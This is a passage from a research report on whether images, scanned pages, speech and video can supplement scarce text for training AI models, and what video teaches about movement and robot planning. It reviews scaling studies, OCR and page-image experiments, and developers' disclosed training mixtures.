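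Mixture-of-experts models narrow the gap, probably because text needs many parameters and a large pool of experts supplies them without adding much compute per token. In models with 16 times as many total experts as active ones, Tong and colleagues found that b was 0.59 for text and 0.64 for images, a difference of 0.05 instead of 0.10. By the same derivation, the ratio of visual data to text would rise about fivefold between 1 billion and 100 billion active parameters, and about tenfold by a trillion.

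Most of the narrowing comes from text, where b rose from 0.53 to 0.59, while b for images barely changed. A hundredfold increase in compute would then require 15 times as much text instead of 11 times. Mixture-of-experts models are therefore easier to train on both kinds of data, but their need for text grows faster, which would make a shortage worse.

Other studies have not found the same asymmetry. The table compares the data exponent b for text and for visual data.

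| Study | Text | Visual data | What the visual loss measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, standard models | 0.53 | 0.63 | Recovering images from noise |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | Recovering images from noise |
| Khandelwal and colleagues, mixture of experts | 0.50 | 0.50 | Predicting discrete image tokens and captions |
| Wu and colleagues, mixture of experts | about 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 | Predicting text that accompanies images |

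Khandelwal and colleagues report an exponent of 0.47 for Shukor and colleagues' models, which also produce only text. The large need for visual data may therefore be specific to models that learn to generate images by removing noise. The studies also count parameters differently, since Khandelwal and colleagues include inactive experts and the other two groups do not. The 14-fold increase is a long extrapolation from small differences in these exponents. If b for images were 0.58 instead of 0.63, the ratio would rise only about threefold between 1 billion and 100 billion parameters.

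## Can text be recovered from page images and recorded speech?

Training on photographs and video frames seems to barely improve a model's ability to predict ordinary text. But many images and recordings contain words, which software can extract cheaply. Printed documents might yield up to 25 trillion tokens and YouTube speech about 7 trillion, compared with around 300 trillion tokens of usable public text. There is also some evidence that models learn more from scientific papers when trained on images of the pages rather than on extracted text.

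### Transcribing printed pages

Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns an image of text into digital text, is now so fast that computing is no longer the main obstacle to recovering text from page images. *DeepSeek-OCR* (Wei, Sun and Li, 2025) describes a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that processes over 200,000 pages a day on a single Nvidia A100 chip. The paper presents the model partly as a way to produce training data, and gives the output of 160 chips as 33 million pages a day. If a page holds 1,000 tokens, that is 33 billion tokens a day.

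The blog post *How much LLM training data is there in the limit* (Educating Silicon, 2024) estimates that there are about 180 million distinct books, which at 90,000 words each come to 21 trillion tokens. US federal court documents add 2.7 trillion tokens and academic papers about 1 trillion. DeepSeek's 160 chips could transcribe all of this in about two years, and 1,600 chips could do it in two and a half months.

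Scanning the books and getting permission to use them would be much harder. Google had scanned 40 million books by 2019, less than a quarter of the total. The US courts charge ten cents a page, so downloading their documents would cost around $1 billion. Some of the 25 trillion tokens already exist in digital form, so OCR would add less than that. Even the full 25 trillion would postpone a shortage by only about a month if training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year.

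### Training on the page itself

Models can learn language from pictures of text alone. *Improving Language Understanding from Screenshots* (2024) describes a model that received only images of text, yet came within 2% of BERT, a text model from Google, on six of eight language tests. A developer could therefore skip OCR and train on the pages directly.

One reason to train on page images directly is that OCR leaves out diagrams and can garble equations and tables. To find out how much this matters, Zhang and colleagues trained on the same scientific PDFs as text and as images. For the text version, the document parser MinerU2.5 converted the pages into about 80 billion text tokens. For the image version, the team discarded blank patches, which left about 20 billion visual tokens, and trained the model to predict the features of the next patch. Both versions also included the same ordinary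 text, about 100 billion tokens judging by the paper's totals.

The team applied both versions to four existing models, gave every model the same instruction training, and tested them all on written questions. The table shows scores on GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (broader knowledge and reasoning). "Start" is the original model with only the instruction training.

| Model | GPQA, start | GPQA, parsed text | GPQA, page images | MMLU-Pro, start | MMLU-Pro, parsed text | MMLU-Pro, page images |
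|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 | 77.84 | 76.24 | 79.29 | 82.31 | 83.91 | 85.09 |
| Qwen 3 | 75.06 | 74.94 | 77.08 | 81.21 | 81.52 | 81.94 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 27.46 | 30.24 | 33.08 | 47.24 | 50.60 | 51.52 |
| Llama 3.1 | 39.71 | 43.88 | 47.10 | 59.48 | 60.64 | 62.77 |

Page images also did better than parsed text on two other tests. They led by 0.6 to 4.8 points on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, and by less than one point on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Including these tests, images did better in all 16 comparisons.

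This consistency is more convincing than the size of any one gain. The team used a version of GPQA with only 198 questions, so a three-point lead amounts to about six questions, and the paper reports no repeated training runs.

Parsed text was also a weak baseline. Training on it lowered Qwen 3.5's GPQA score by 1.6 points, which accounts for about half of the images' three-point lead. The team did not train a version on the ordinary text alone, so it is hard to tell how much the page images helped and how much the parsed text hurt. A better parser might narrow the gap.

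At face value, each visual token in this experiment was worth at least four text tokens, whereas a visual token from a photograph seems to be worth almost nothing. The obvious difference is that a page image contains writing. Nearly every mark on the page is also meant to tell the reader something, unlike the leaves and walls in ordinary footage.

To see where the advantage came from, Zhang and colleagues sorted test examples by how much visual structure they contained. Page images and parsed text did equally well on examples that were mostly plain text, and the images' advantage grew with the number of figures, equations and tables. However, the researchers sorted only the test examples this way, not the pages used for training.

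*Exploring Visual Pretraining for Learning Language Intelligence* (2026), an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, provides a more direct check. On two difficult mathematics tests, a model with 1.8 billion parameters did about as well when trained on page images as when trained on text containing the same information. With real PDF pages, which contained figures and formulas, training on images gave better results than training on text. Across several models and four mathematics tests, the paper reports an average score up to 40.2% higher than with text-only training. This percentage is relative to the text-trained model's score, so for a weak model it can mean a gain of only a few points.

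Page images therefore seem to help because they keep information that a parser discards. A developer could use them to get more from existing scientific papers and textbooks, but should expect little benefit for novels, news articles and other plain prose, which make up much of the available text. The experiments don't show that photographs or ordinary video would improve a model's language in the same way.

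The training also taught the model to match page images to their text. Given a page image and 100 candidate texts, the model ranked the correct text first 99% of the time, up from 64% without the visual training. This training never paired images with text, so the model must have connected them through the parameters that process both.

### Fitting more text into each token

Page images took a quarter as many tokens as the parsed text in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Researchers call this optical compression. It works because a visual token can take far more values than a text token, so it can represent several words at once. Compression could reduce the computation needed to process long documents, but it doesn't increase the supply of text.

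DeepSeek-OCR drew attention to the idea in 2025. Its encoder cuts a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 4,096 patches and merges every 16 into one, which leaves 256 visual tokens. A small language model then writes out the text from these tokens. At lower resolutions, the encoder can represent a page in as few as 64 tokens. Wei and colleagues measured a precision of about 97% when the page held fewer than ten times as many text tokens as visual tokens, and about 60% when it held 20 times as many.

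The model reaches part of this accuracy by guessing. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) replaced some words on test pages with absurd ones, such as "breadflutter" for "butterfly", and filled other pages with random letters. The table shows the average precision in percent.

| Text on the page | 64 visual tokens | 100 visual tokens | 256 visual tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
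| Ordinary English | 88.0 | 95.2 | 97.9 |
| Some words replaced | 76.8 | 91.6 | 97.3 |
| Random letters | 19.8 | 42.1 | 61.7 |

The model often wrote a real word in place of a strange one, for example "Square" where the page had "Squeaker". PaddleOCR-v5, a conventional system that keeps character recognition separate from language modeling, still scored 89.5% on random letters. Few real documents consist of random letters, but names, part numbers and formulas are also hard to guess from context. Such errors could be a problem in training data because a wrong word that fits the sentence is hard to filter out.

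Lee, Yang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Optical Context Compression Is Just (Bad) Autoencoding*, tested whether images are a good way to compress text. They compressed 1,000-token passages from Wikipedia either with DeepSeek's image encoder or with methods that work directly on the vectors of the text tokens. They then trained a model to predict the text that followed each passage. The image version did about as well as deleting the beginning of the passage and keeping the rest as text. A small network that compressed the vectors directly did better at every level of compression.

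Images were more useful for finding a particular fact in the passage. At roughly fourfold compression, the average log-likelihood of the correct answer (closer to zero is better) was −1.75 with images and −2.60 with deletion. The small network was again slightly ahead at −1.66, and the full passage gave −1.07. Lee and colleagues ran each experiment only once and tested only one image encoder. Their main objection is that turning digital text into a picture discards vectors the model has already learned, so the encoder has to recover the same information from pixels. That objection doesn't apply to scanned pages, which have no digital text.

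Models can also transcribe a compressed page more easily than they can use its content. *VTCBench* (2025) reports that most models transcribed such pages well but did poorly when they had to connect information across a long document. *Same Semantics, Different Paths* (2026) reviews other tests and reaches the same conclusion. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Tokens* compared five models, and only those from the Claude and Qwen families benefited from receiving text as images. With images, these models used three to five times fewer tokens, but their answers exactly matched the correct ones only 43% to 77% of the time. Keeping identifiers as text and using images for more structured content raised this to between 87% and 89%.

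Further training can close some of the gap. In *See the Text*, Xing, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow instructions presented as images, which took 4.43 times fewer tokens than text. Its average score on five tests was 37.8, compared with 37.3 for the original model given ordinary text. But the average is misleading because it includes a 15.6-point gain on a sentiment test. Without that test, the average fell from 39.4 to 36.1. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 61.9 to 52.5. The token savings were larger for languages that text tokenizers handle badly, reaching a factor of 13 for Georgian.

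### How much speech there is

Even a large video collection may contain relatively little text in its speech. At about 12,000 tokens per hour of continuous talk, ten million hours would yield 0.12 trillion tokens, about 0.3% of the 36 trillion tokens Alibaba used to train Qwen3.

Educating Silicon makes a similar calculation for all of YouTube, starting from 14.7 billion public videos averaging 10.25 minutes. In the study that supplied the number of videos, 54% had speech in the first minute and 18% showed a person talking to the camera. The blog post assumes that a quarter of videos contain useful speech, at 140 words a minute:

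14.7 billion videos × 0.25 × 10.25 minutes × 140 words ≈ 5.3 trillion words

This is about 7 trillion tokens. The one-quarter figure is a guess. Counting every video with speech in the first minute would raise the total to 15 trillion. Even if people talked nonstop in every video on the site, the total would be only about 30 trillion, a tenth of the estimated stock of usable text.

Seven trillion tokens would postpone a shortage by about ten days at the historical growth rate. This somewhat understates the contribution of speech, because the 300 trillion tokens of text include up to five passes over the same material. Five passes over the unfiltered YouTube transcripts would provide 35 trillion tokens and delay the shortage by about six weeks.

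Other recordings don't change this much. Educating Silicon puts TikTok at 4.9 trillion tokens, podcasts at 0.75 trillion, radio archives at 0.6 trillion and television at 0.07 trillion. New uploads also add text slowly. At 500 hours of video a minute, and with the same assumptions about speech, YouTube gains around 0.7 trillion tokens a year.

In April 2024, The New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos with Whisper, its speech-recognition model, and trained GPT-4 on the text. A million hours of speech yields at most about 12 billion tokens. Educating Silicon cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4's training set held around 6.5 trillion distinct tokens, so the transcripts would have made up about 0.2% of it.

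### Turning lectures into training text

A small amount of text can still be valuable if it covers things that other sources don't. One contributor to *Whisper's Wild Implications*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, doubts that transcripts add such coverage. The contributor argues that a model already good at English will not get better at coding, mathematics or medicine from text that contains nothing new on those subjects, and will only get better at predicting the kind of text found on YouTube.

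That is true of most videos, but some are lessons. *2.5 Years in Class* (2025), from Zhejiang University and Alibaba, describes an attempt to turn such videos into something like a textbook. The researchers used a language model to list 3,915 topics in mathematics, physics, chemistry, earth science, engineering and computer science. They searched YouTube for each topic, kept the top 50 results and removed duplicates and unsuitable videos, which left about 160,000. Another language model then checked the transcripts for relevance, useful content and transcription errors. About 75,000 videos passed, totaling 22,697 hours.

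The raw transcripts were not good enough to train on. Teachers speak informally and use filler phrases, so the transcripts had a much higher perplexity than standard training text. The team had a 72-billion-parameter model rewrite them to be more fluent without changing the meaning. Doing the same for 7 trillion tokens of YouTube speech would take about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than 1% of the compute used in the largest training run on public record. The resulting training data would be partly AI-generated and would contain any mistakes the rewriting model introduced.

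The team also extracted text from the screen. It selected frames where the picture had changed noticeably, ran OCR on the slides and blackboards, and dropped text that was nearly the same as in the preceding frames. Finally, it arranged the frames, the on-screen text and the rewritten speech in the order they appeared.

The speech came to 259 million tokens, or 11,400 an hour, close to the 12,000 expected from continuous talk. The on-screen text came to about 500 million, nearly twice as much. Counting only speech can therefore miss about two-thirds of the text in a lecture, though slides often repeat what the teacher says and most videos have no slides. At the combined rate for speech and on-screen text, a trillion tokens would take about 30 million hours of lessons, over 1,300 times as many as the team collected.

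Models trained on the textbook did better on ScienceQA and MathVista, two tests of science and mathematics, than models trained on similar datasets built from illustrated web pages. They also made better use of worked examples in the prompt. They trained on the video frames as well as the words, so the gains can't be credited to the transcripts alone. One likely reason for the gains is that the pictures in a lesson follow from one another. The textbook scored 0.69 on a measure of how closely the images in a document are related, while the web-page datasets scored between 0.32 and 0.41.

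## What does video teach that text does not?

Video mainly teaches a model how things move and what is likely to happen after an action. Models trained on video recognize movements better, and robots can use these models' predictions to plan. But much of what looks like visual ability comes from text, and some of the clearest gains from video came from only a small part of the available video.

Visual data has done little to improve models' performance on text tasks, apart from a possible gain on written spatial questions. Its value therefore depends on how much it improves abilities that involve seeing or acting.

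### Answering questions about images

Tong and colleagues trained a model on 100 billion tokens of questions about images. They found that replacing 80 billion of those tokens with raw video, captioned images or text made the model better at answering such questions.

Raw video helped models answer questions about images, even though the video contained no questions or captions. Plain text also helped, so the experiment doesn't show that video taught anything text could not.

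Repeated training data may explain part of the result. Elsewhere in the paper, the team uses a set of about 7 million examples for this task. If the questions came from that set, 100 billion tokens would work out to about 14,000 per example, far more than an image and a short conversation need. The model would have trained on the same questions many times, so almost any new data might have been more useful.

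At the larger scale described earlier (520 billion text tokens), adding multimodal data also made models better at these questions, whichever type of visual encoder they used. That data included captioned images as well as video, and the team found captioned images essential for this task. The tests also use still images, so they don't measure whether a model understands movement.

### Visual ability that comes from text

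Text alone can prepare a model for many visual tasks. In *Learning to See Before Seeing*, Han, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained language models on different kinds of text. They then connected each model to a visual encoder and trained them all on the same million captioned images and 3.5 million instructions, 2 million of which included an image. Differences in the models' visual scores therefore had to come from the text or from chance.

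In one experiment, the group trained 16 models with 3 billion parameters, each on 30 billion tokens from a single source, then tested them on skills such as counting objects and judging depth. The best models, which scored above 42%, had trained either on reasoning-heavy text, such as code, mathematics and academic writing, or on text that often describes how things look, such as writing about art and food.

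When the group varied the share of each kind of text in the training data, a small amount of visual description helped, but adding more soon stopped making a difference. Text with a lot of reasoning kept improving the visual scores until it made up about 75% of the data. The best of the 24 mixtures tested had about 60% reasoning text and 15% visual description. It averaged 32.7% on 16 visual tests, compared with 30.7% for the worst.

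The group then trained two models with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens each. One used a mixture chosen for language tests, and the other had more code, mathematics and academic text. The second averaged 38.6% on the visual tests, compared with 37.3% for the first. Changing the text can therefore improve a model's visual scores without extra images, although the gain here was modest.

Reasoning about an image seems to depend more on text training than perceiving its contents does. Training on reasoning text helped with three different visual encoders. Removing perception examples from the image instruction data lowered scores most on reading text and charts and on general questions about pictures. Removing reasoning examples had a smaller effect.

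These results may overstate what text can do, because some visual questions can be answered without seeing the image. Han and colleagues showed this by adding a round of training on image questions without the images. This training raised the two larger models' average visual scores by about 0.9 points. The biggest gains were on questions that require knowledge, but scores on reading text and charts fell.

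The experiments show that a model trained on suitable text needs fewer images to do well. They don't show that a model can learn to see from text alone, because all the models also trained on images before the tests. The group used only still images and did not test whether text can prepare a model for video in the same way.

### Recognizing and anticipating movement

Video should have its clearest advantage in teaching movement. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes a visual encoder that Meta trained, without captions, on more than a million hours of video and a million images. During training, parts of each clip are hidden, and the model predicts their features from the rest. As in the feature-prediction methods described earlier, the model doesn't have to reproduce the exact position of every leaf or blade of grass.

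To compare encoders, the team froze each one and trained a small classifier on its output. Something-Something and Diving-48 test whether a model can tell movements apart, while ImageNet tests whether it can name the main object in a photograph. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Encoder | Training data | Something-Something | Diving-48 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Images | 50.7 | 82.5 | 86.1 |
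| SigLIP 2 | Captioned images | 49.9 | 75.3 | 88.0 |
| V-JEPA 2 | Video and images | 75.3 | 90.1 | 84.6 |

V-JEPA 2 did much better at recognizing movements and slightly worse at recognizing objects. The comparison isn't fully controlled, because the encoders trained on different datasets, and V-JEPA 2's data included clips from the Something-Something collection without their labels. But InternVideo2, another encoder trained on video, scored 69.7% on the same test, so most of the advantage probably comes from training on video in general.

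V-JEPA 2 was also better than the previous best system at predicting what someone would do next. The test used 100 hours of first-person cooking video. Given footage ending one second before an action began, each system had five guesses to name the action. V-JEPA 2 succeeded 39.7% of the time, averaged over types of action, compared with 27.6% for the older system. The older system was built around a language model and had 8 billion parameters, about eight times as many as V-JEPA 2's encoder. A model can learn from text that people often turn on the tap before washing dishes, but not that a particular person is reaching for it. V-JEPA 2's accuracy fell when it had to predict further ahead, and the test covered only kitchens.

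More video improved the encoder only slightly. Going from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average score on six recognition tests by one point. Selecting suitable scenes from a large YouTube collection, instead of using it unfiltered, raised the average by 1.4 points, so the choice of footage mattered at least as much as the amount.

### Predicting the result of an action

A robot also needs to predict how its own actions will change a scene. Researchers call a model that does this a world model, and Tong and colleagues tested whether general training on text and visual data could produce one.

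They used a navigation test that Amir Bar and colleagues developed in 2025. Each training example contains four frames from a camera on a moving robot, a movement, and the frame the camera recorded afterwards. The movement is written as ordinary text, with numbers for the distance and the turn. The model learns to generate the final frame from the first four and the movement.

In the test, the model receives an image of the place the robot should reach, and a planning program searches for a route:

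1. The program randomly generates 120 sequences of eight movements, each covering two seconds.
2. For each sequence, the model generates the eight frames that the robot's camera should record.
3. The program compares the last frame of each sequence with the goal image and selects the five closest matches.
4. It averages the movements in those five sequences to produce a plan.

The team then measured how far the plan was from the path a real robot had taken. No robot had to carry out the plan, so the test measures prediction and planning but not control. Planning is also slow, since two seconds of movement requires 960 generated frames.

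The baseline model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data. Doubling this to 100 billion improved its plans moderately. Adding 50 billion tokens of text, captioned images or video instead improved them more. Raw video helped the most at the same token count, which makes this better evidence for video than the question-answering test.

In a second experiment, the team kept the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance improved little beyond about 1%, or 2 billion tokens. The model had apparently learned most of what it needed from the other data.

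However, besides passive video, that other data included clips with written descriptions of the action that connects one part of the clip to the next. The team had used another model to write about 12 million of these descriptions. The model being trained could therefore learn to predict the results of actions from data other than the navigation data, and the 1% figure might be higher without these clips.

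The trained model could also follow plain-language commands that were unlike its navigation data. Given four frames and the instruction "get out of the shadow!", it generated frames in which the camera moved accordingly. The team presents these results as examples and doesn't report how often such commands worked.

### Planning with a robot arm

Assran and colleagues used a similar method to control real robot arms. They froze the V-JEPA 2 encoder and trained a second network, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot video. The footage was labeled with the arm's position, angle and grip in each frame, but not with the task or whether the attempt succeeded. The network learned to predict the features of the next frame from the current frame and the arm's movement.

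To plan, a program looks for the movements a₁, …, a_T that minimize

distance = ‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_goal‖₁

Here P is the network's prediction, s is the current state of the arm, z is the features of the current frame, and z_goal is the features of a picture of the goal. The bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The arm makes the first movement, the camera takes a new picture, and the program plans again. Each movement covers at most about 13 centimeters.

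The team tested the system in two laboratories that did not appear in its training data and compared it with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. The table shows success rates from 20 attempts at each task.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
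| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

Octo was trained on more than a million recorded robot attempts, and V-JEPA 2's planning network on 23,000. This suggests that ordinary video can replace a large amount of robot data, which is slow and expensive to collect. But the two systems choose movements in different ways, which may account for much of the gap in their results. A cleaner test would use the same planning network with an encoder trained only on still images.

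The results are also imprecise. With 20 attempts, a success rate of 65% has a margin of error of about 21 points. The system completed the whole pick-and-place task with the box more often than the grasping task alone, even though the longer task includes a grasp.

The team also gave the system a lot of help. For pick-and-place tasks, the team supplied pictures of two intermediate steps as well as the final goal. They also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Planning further ahead is difficult because prediction errors add up and the number of possible movement sequences grows exponentially.

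More video did not guarantee better control. The team adapted an earlier version of Nvidia's Cosmos, a video generator trained on 20 million hours of footage, to the same robot data. In one laboratory, it failed every pick-and-place attempt, while V-JEPA 2 succeeded in 80% of attempts with the cup and 50% with the box. Generating video was slow, so Cosmos needed four minutes to plan each movement. V-JEPA 2 needed 16 seconds and considered ten times as many options. Cosmos might have done better with more time, but taking an hour to move a cup would be impractical.

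### Solving visual tasks by generating video

A video generator can also solve some visual tasks without further training. Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, tested Google's Veo 3 by giving it an image and a written instruction. Veo generated an eight-second video starting from the image. To solve a maze, for example, it had to show a red circle moving along the path to a green one without crossing a wall.

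The group generated 18,384 videos, covering 62 tasks that it judged by eye and seven that it measured more systematically. For most of the measured tasks, it reported Veo's best result from up to ten attempts.

Veo 3 solved 78% of mazes on a five-by-five grid within ten attempts, compared with 14% for Veo 2, released a few months earlier. It scored 0.74 on outlining objects, where 1 is perfect, about the same as Google's image generator Nano Banana at 0.73. On detecting edges, it scored 0.77, while the best specialized system scored 0.90. It did worse than guessing on puzzles that required rotating or reflecting an object.

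Counting the best of ten attempts makes the system look more reliable than it is. If every maze were equally hard, a success rate of only 14% per attempt would solve 78% of them within ten attempts. The true rate may be higher because some mazes are easier than others, but a user would still need a way to recognize the correct video.

Results also depended on the wording of the instruction. On a task of completing a symmetrical pattern, scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for recognizable shapes and 64 for random ones. Wiedemer and colleagues argue that the scores are a lower bound, since a better prompt might reveal abilities that the tests missed.

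Some of Veo's ability may come from text. Before Veo generates a video, a language model rewrites the instruction, and the group thinks this model probably solved some of the tasks itself, such as Sudoku puzzles. To check, the group gave three of the main tasks to Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model that accepts images, and Gemini couldn't solve them reliably from the image alone. But when the group wrote the mazes out as text characters, Gemini beat Veo on small mazes and fell behind only on larger ones. A problem that seems to require vision can therefore become easier for a language model when it is presented as text.

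### Physical laws or plausible appearance

A model could generate a realistic video of a falling ball by imitating similar clips, without having learned the law of gravity. It would then fail when the ball was much faster or heavier than any in its training data. Wiedemer and colleagues show Veo 3 producing believable examples of floating, burning and air resistance, but they did not measure how well it had learned physics because other researchers had already developed tests for that.

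Bingyi Kang and colleagues ran one such test in 2024. They trained video generators on simulations of simple objects moving and colliding according to the laws of mechanics. The models predicted new videos accurately when conditions resembled those in training, but failed outside that range. They seemed to copy the closest training example, and they gave color more weight than size or speed when matching it. More data and larger models did not fix these failures.

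Tests with real footage were similarly discouraging. In early 2025, Saman Motamed and colleagues had several video generators, including OpenAI's Sora, continue footage of physical events, then compared the results with what actually happened. They found the models' physical understanding very limited, and models that produced more realistic-looking video were not better at physics. Three of the researchers also worked on the optimistic Veo 3 study later that year.

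These tests used older models, and results about video generators can become outdated quickly. Veo 3 improved greatly on Veo 2, though this was measured on mazes and other visual tasks, not on physics. Kang and colleagues also found that their models handled new combinations of familiar elements better as training grew. A model trained on a large share of the world's video would meet few completely unfamiliar situations, so it might predict well in practice without having learned a general law. It would be less trustworthy for designing a new machine or predicting a rare accident.

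In 2025, Quentin Garrido and colleagues, many of whom also worked on V-JEPA 2, showed models pairs of clips, one of which contained an impossible event, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and checked which clip produced the larger prediction error. Models that predicted features usually had a larger error on the impossible clip. Models that predicted pixels, and language models that accepted video, performed closer to chance. This suggests that the choice of what to predict may limit models more than video itself does.

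Garrido and colleagues found that even a model trained on a single week of distinct video did better than chance. Knowing that objects don't vanish falls far short of knowing the laws of mechanics, but it seems to require very little of the world's footage. V-JEPA 2's robot planning is similarly undemanding, because the system only has to predict the effect of a small movement before it takes another picture.

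### Robots controlled by general-purpose models

Developers have since begun to combine these abilities in one system. Nvidia's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a model that can answer questions about images and video, generate video, simulate the effects of actions and choose actions for a robot. Earlier systems generally used separate models for these jobs. A model that also understands language could, in principle, follow a written instruction. V-JEPA 2 needed pictures of the goal, which was one of its main limitations.

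When Nvidia wrote the report, a version of Cosmos 3 with further training ranked first among robot-control models on RoboArena, a public leaderboard. On 4 June 2026, Feng (2026) reported in *China just beat Nvidia on a global robotics ranking* that the Chinese start-up Spirit AI had since taken first place. These rankings show that models trained partly on video can control robots well, but they compare complete systems, so they don't measure how much the video contributed.

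General-purpose language models have recently become strong competitors to such specialized systems. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that they rank first and second on its index of robot-control tests, ahead of every model designed for robots, though Playground sells evaluations of such models.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) describes a test in which general-purpose models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model gets five practice attempts per task and can keep only the notes and code it writes. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

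Neither the index nor the humanoid test isolates the effect of video. The leading models accept images as well as text, and their developers haven't published the full training mixtures or tested versions trained without video. Much of their success could come from reasoning and programming, which the models can learn from text. In the humanoid test, a model scores better if it writes useful code and notes after a few failures.

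How well a language model can operate a robot also depends on the control software. Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to move a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a controller that had already learned basic movements. The language model then decides what to do, and the controller supplies much of the physical skill.

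A simulated competition called RoboColiseum showed a similar division. *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, from the Chinese news site 华尔街见闻, reports that four leading general-purpose models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space. But all four lost to a specialized model called Paimon on tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one test, a general-purpose model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it awkwardly. After the testers added a written hint to hold the pot by its handles, the model lifted it steadily with both hands.

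## What do leading models train on, and what else has stretched the supply of text?

Developers who publish figures on their training data mostly add images and video to a model that has already trained on trillions of tokens of text. They say they do this so that the model can see, draw or use a computer, and they rarely cite a shortage of text. To get more out of text, they filter, rewrite and repeat it, and they train models on problems whose answers a program can check.

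### What developers disclose

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes a typical case. Moonshot had trained Kimi K2, a language model with about a trillion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens of text. For K2.5, it trained a nearly finished version of that model on roughly 15 trillion more tokens of mixed text and visual data. The visual data included captioned images, illustrated documents, scanned pages, video, and screenshots of people using software. Moonshot wanted an agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, and screenshots are obvious training data for one.

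Alibaba's Qwen3.5 also trained on text and visual data together. Alibaba Cloud's announcement, *Qwen3.5*, reports far more "visual-text tokens" than Qwen3 had but gives no count. Elsewhere, Alibaba puts the number at "trillions". Two other reports give a breakdown, *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026), on a version of Qwen3.5 that also handles sound, and *Emu3.5*, on the successor to Emu3, which also learns to predict discrete visual tokens.

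| Model | Tokens in this training | Text only | Images and video | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | about 15 trillion | not disclosed | not disclosed | Kimi K2, after about 15 trillion text tokens |
| Qwen3.5 | "trillions" | not disclosed | not disclosed | not disclosed |
| Qwen3.5-Omni | 4.3 trillion | 21% | 32% (another 46% is audio) | Qwen3.5 |
| Emu3.5 | 13.8 trillion | about 20% | about 80%, with captions and transcripts | Qwen3, after 36 trillion tokens |

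Emu3.5 is the only one of the four known to have trained mostly on video. Frames and transcripts from internet videos made up 55% of its data, or about 7.6 trillion tokens. They came from 63 million videos totaling 6.8 million hours, which is half the length of LAION-BVD and about 0.3% of YouTube. At the team's average of 0.27 frames per second and up to 1,024 tokens per frame, that footage comes to nearly 7 trillion tokens, so the model trained on it about once.

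The team also removed videos of people talking to the camera. These contain a lot of speech and few new pictures, so a developer short of text would have had good reason to keep them. The model was built to generate images and simulate scenes, and the team included plain text to preserve the model's language ability, which came from Qwen3.

Alibaba advertises over 100 million hours of "audio-visual" training data for Qwen3.5-Omni, but most of that is probably sound without pictures. The model's audio encoder produces 6.25 tokens per second, or 22,500 an hour, so the 1.99 trillion audio tokens could cover 88 million hours. The 0.29 trillion tokens of video with sound could cover at most 13 million hours, even if the pictures took up no tokens.

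The model scored lower than Qwen3.5-Plus on 12 of 14 text tests, tied on one and did better on one, for an average loss of about 1.4 points. The report describes the two models' text ability as on par. Qwen3.5-Plus had also trained on images, and the two models had different instruction training, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of vision. Still, trillions of extra tokens, four-fifths of them from audio, images and video, brought no general gain on text.

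Of these developers, Alibaba comes closest to claiming that visual data improves a model's general abilities. It lists the extra visual-text tokens among the reasons Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, matches an earlier model with over a trillion. Before any instruction training, Qwen3.5 scored 54.6% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, compared with 47.5% for a large Qwen3 model. But Alibaba also added science and reasoning data, filtered more strictly and changed the architecture, and it didn't separate these effects in its announcement.

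Meta, Google and OpenAI have mostly described their visual data without giving amounts. When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said the training data contained more than 30 trillion tokens of text, images and video, but gave no breakdown. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 lists images, audio and video among the pretraining data. OpenAI's 2024 safety report on GPT-4o says such data teaches the model to interpret and produce material other than text, which is again a visual purpose. All three models are now old. Stanford HAI noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not disclosed how much data they used for several of their largest models.

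### Visual data hidden in the encoder

The published shares leave out a large amount of visual data because many models use a pretrained encoder. Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* that Google trained SigLIP 2 on 40 billion image-text samples. At 256 tokens per image, that is about 10 trillion visual tokens, comparable to the total Emu3.5 was trained on. Moonshot started K2.5's encoder from an earlier SigLIP and trained it on about a trillion more tokens before joining it to the language model.

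Pretraining the image encoder separately may be unnecessary. Brown and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, trained models from scratch and counted the compute for every stage, including the encoder's. With a 1.7-billion-parameter language model and a total budget of about 10²² FLOP, an encoder trained alongside the language model did as well as one trained on images first. When pretraining the encoder took 60% of the budget, the model did clearly worse on both text and images.

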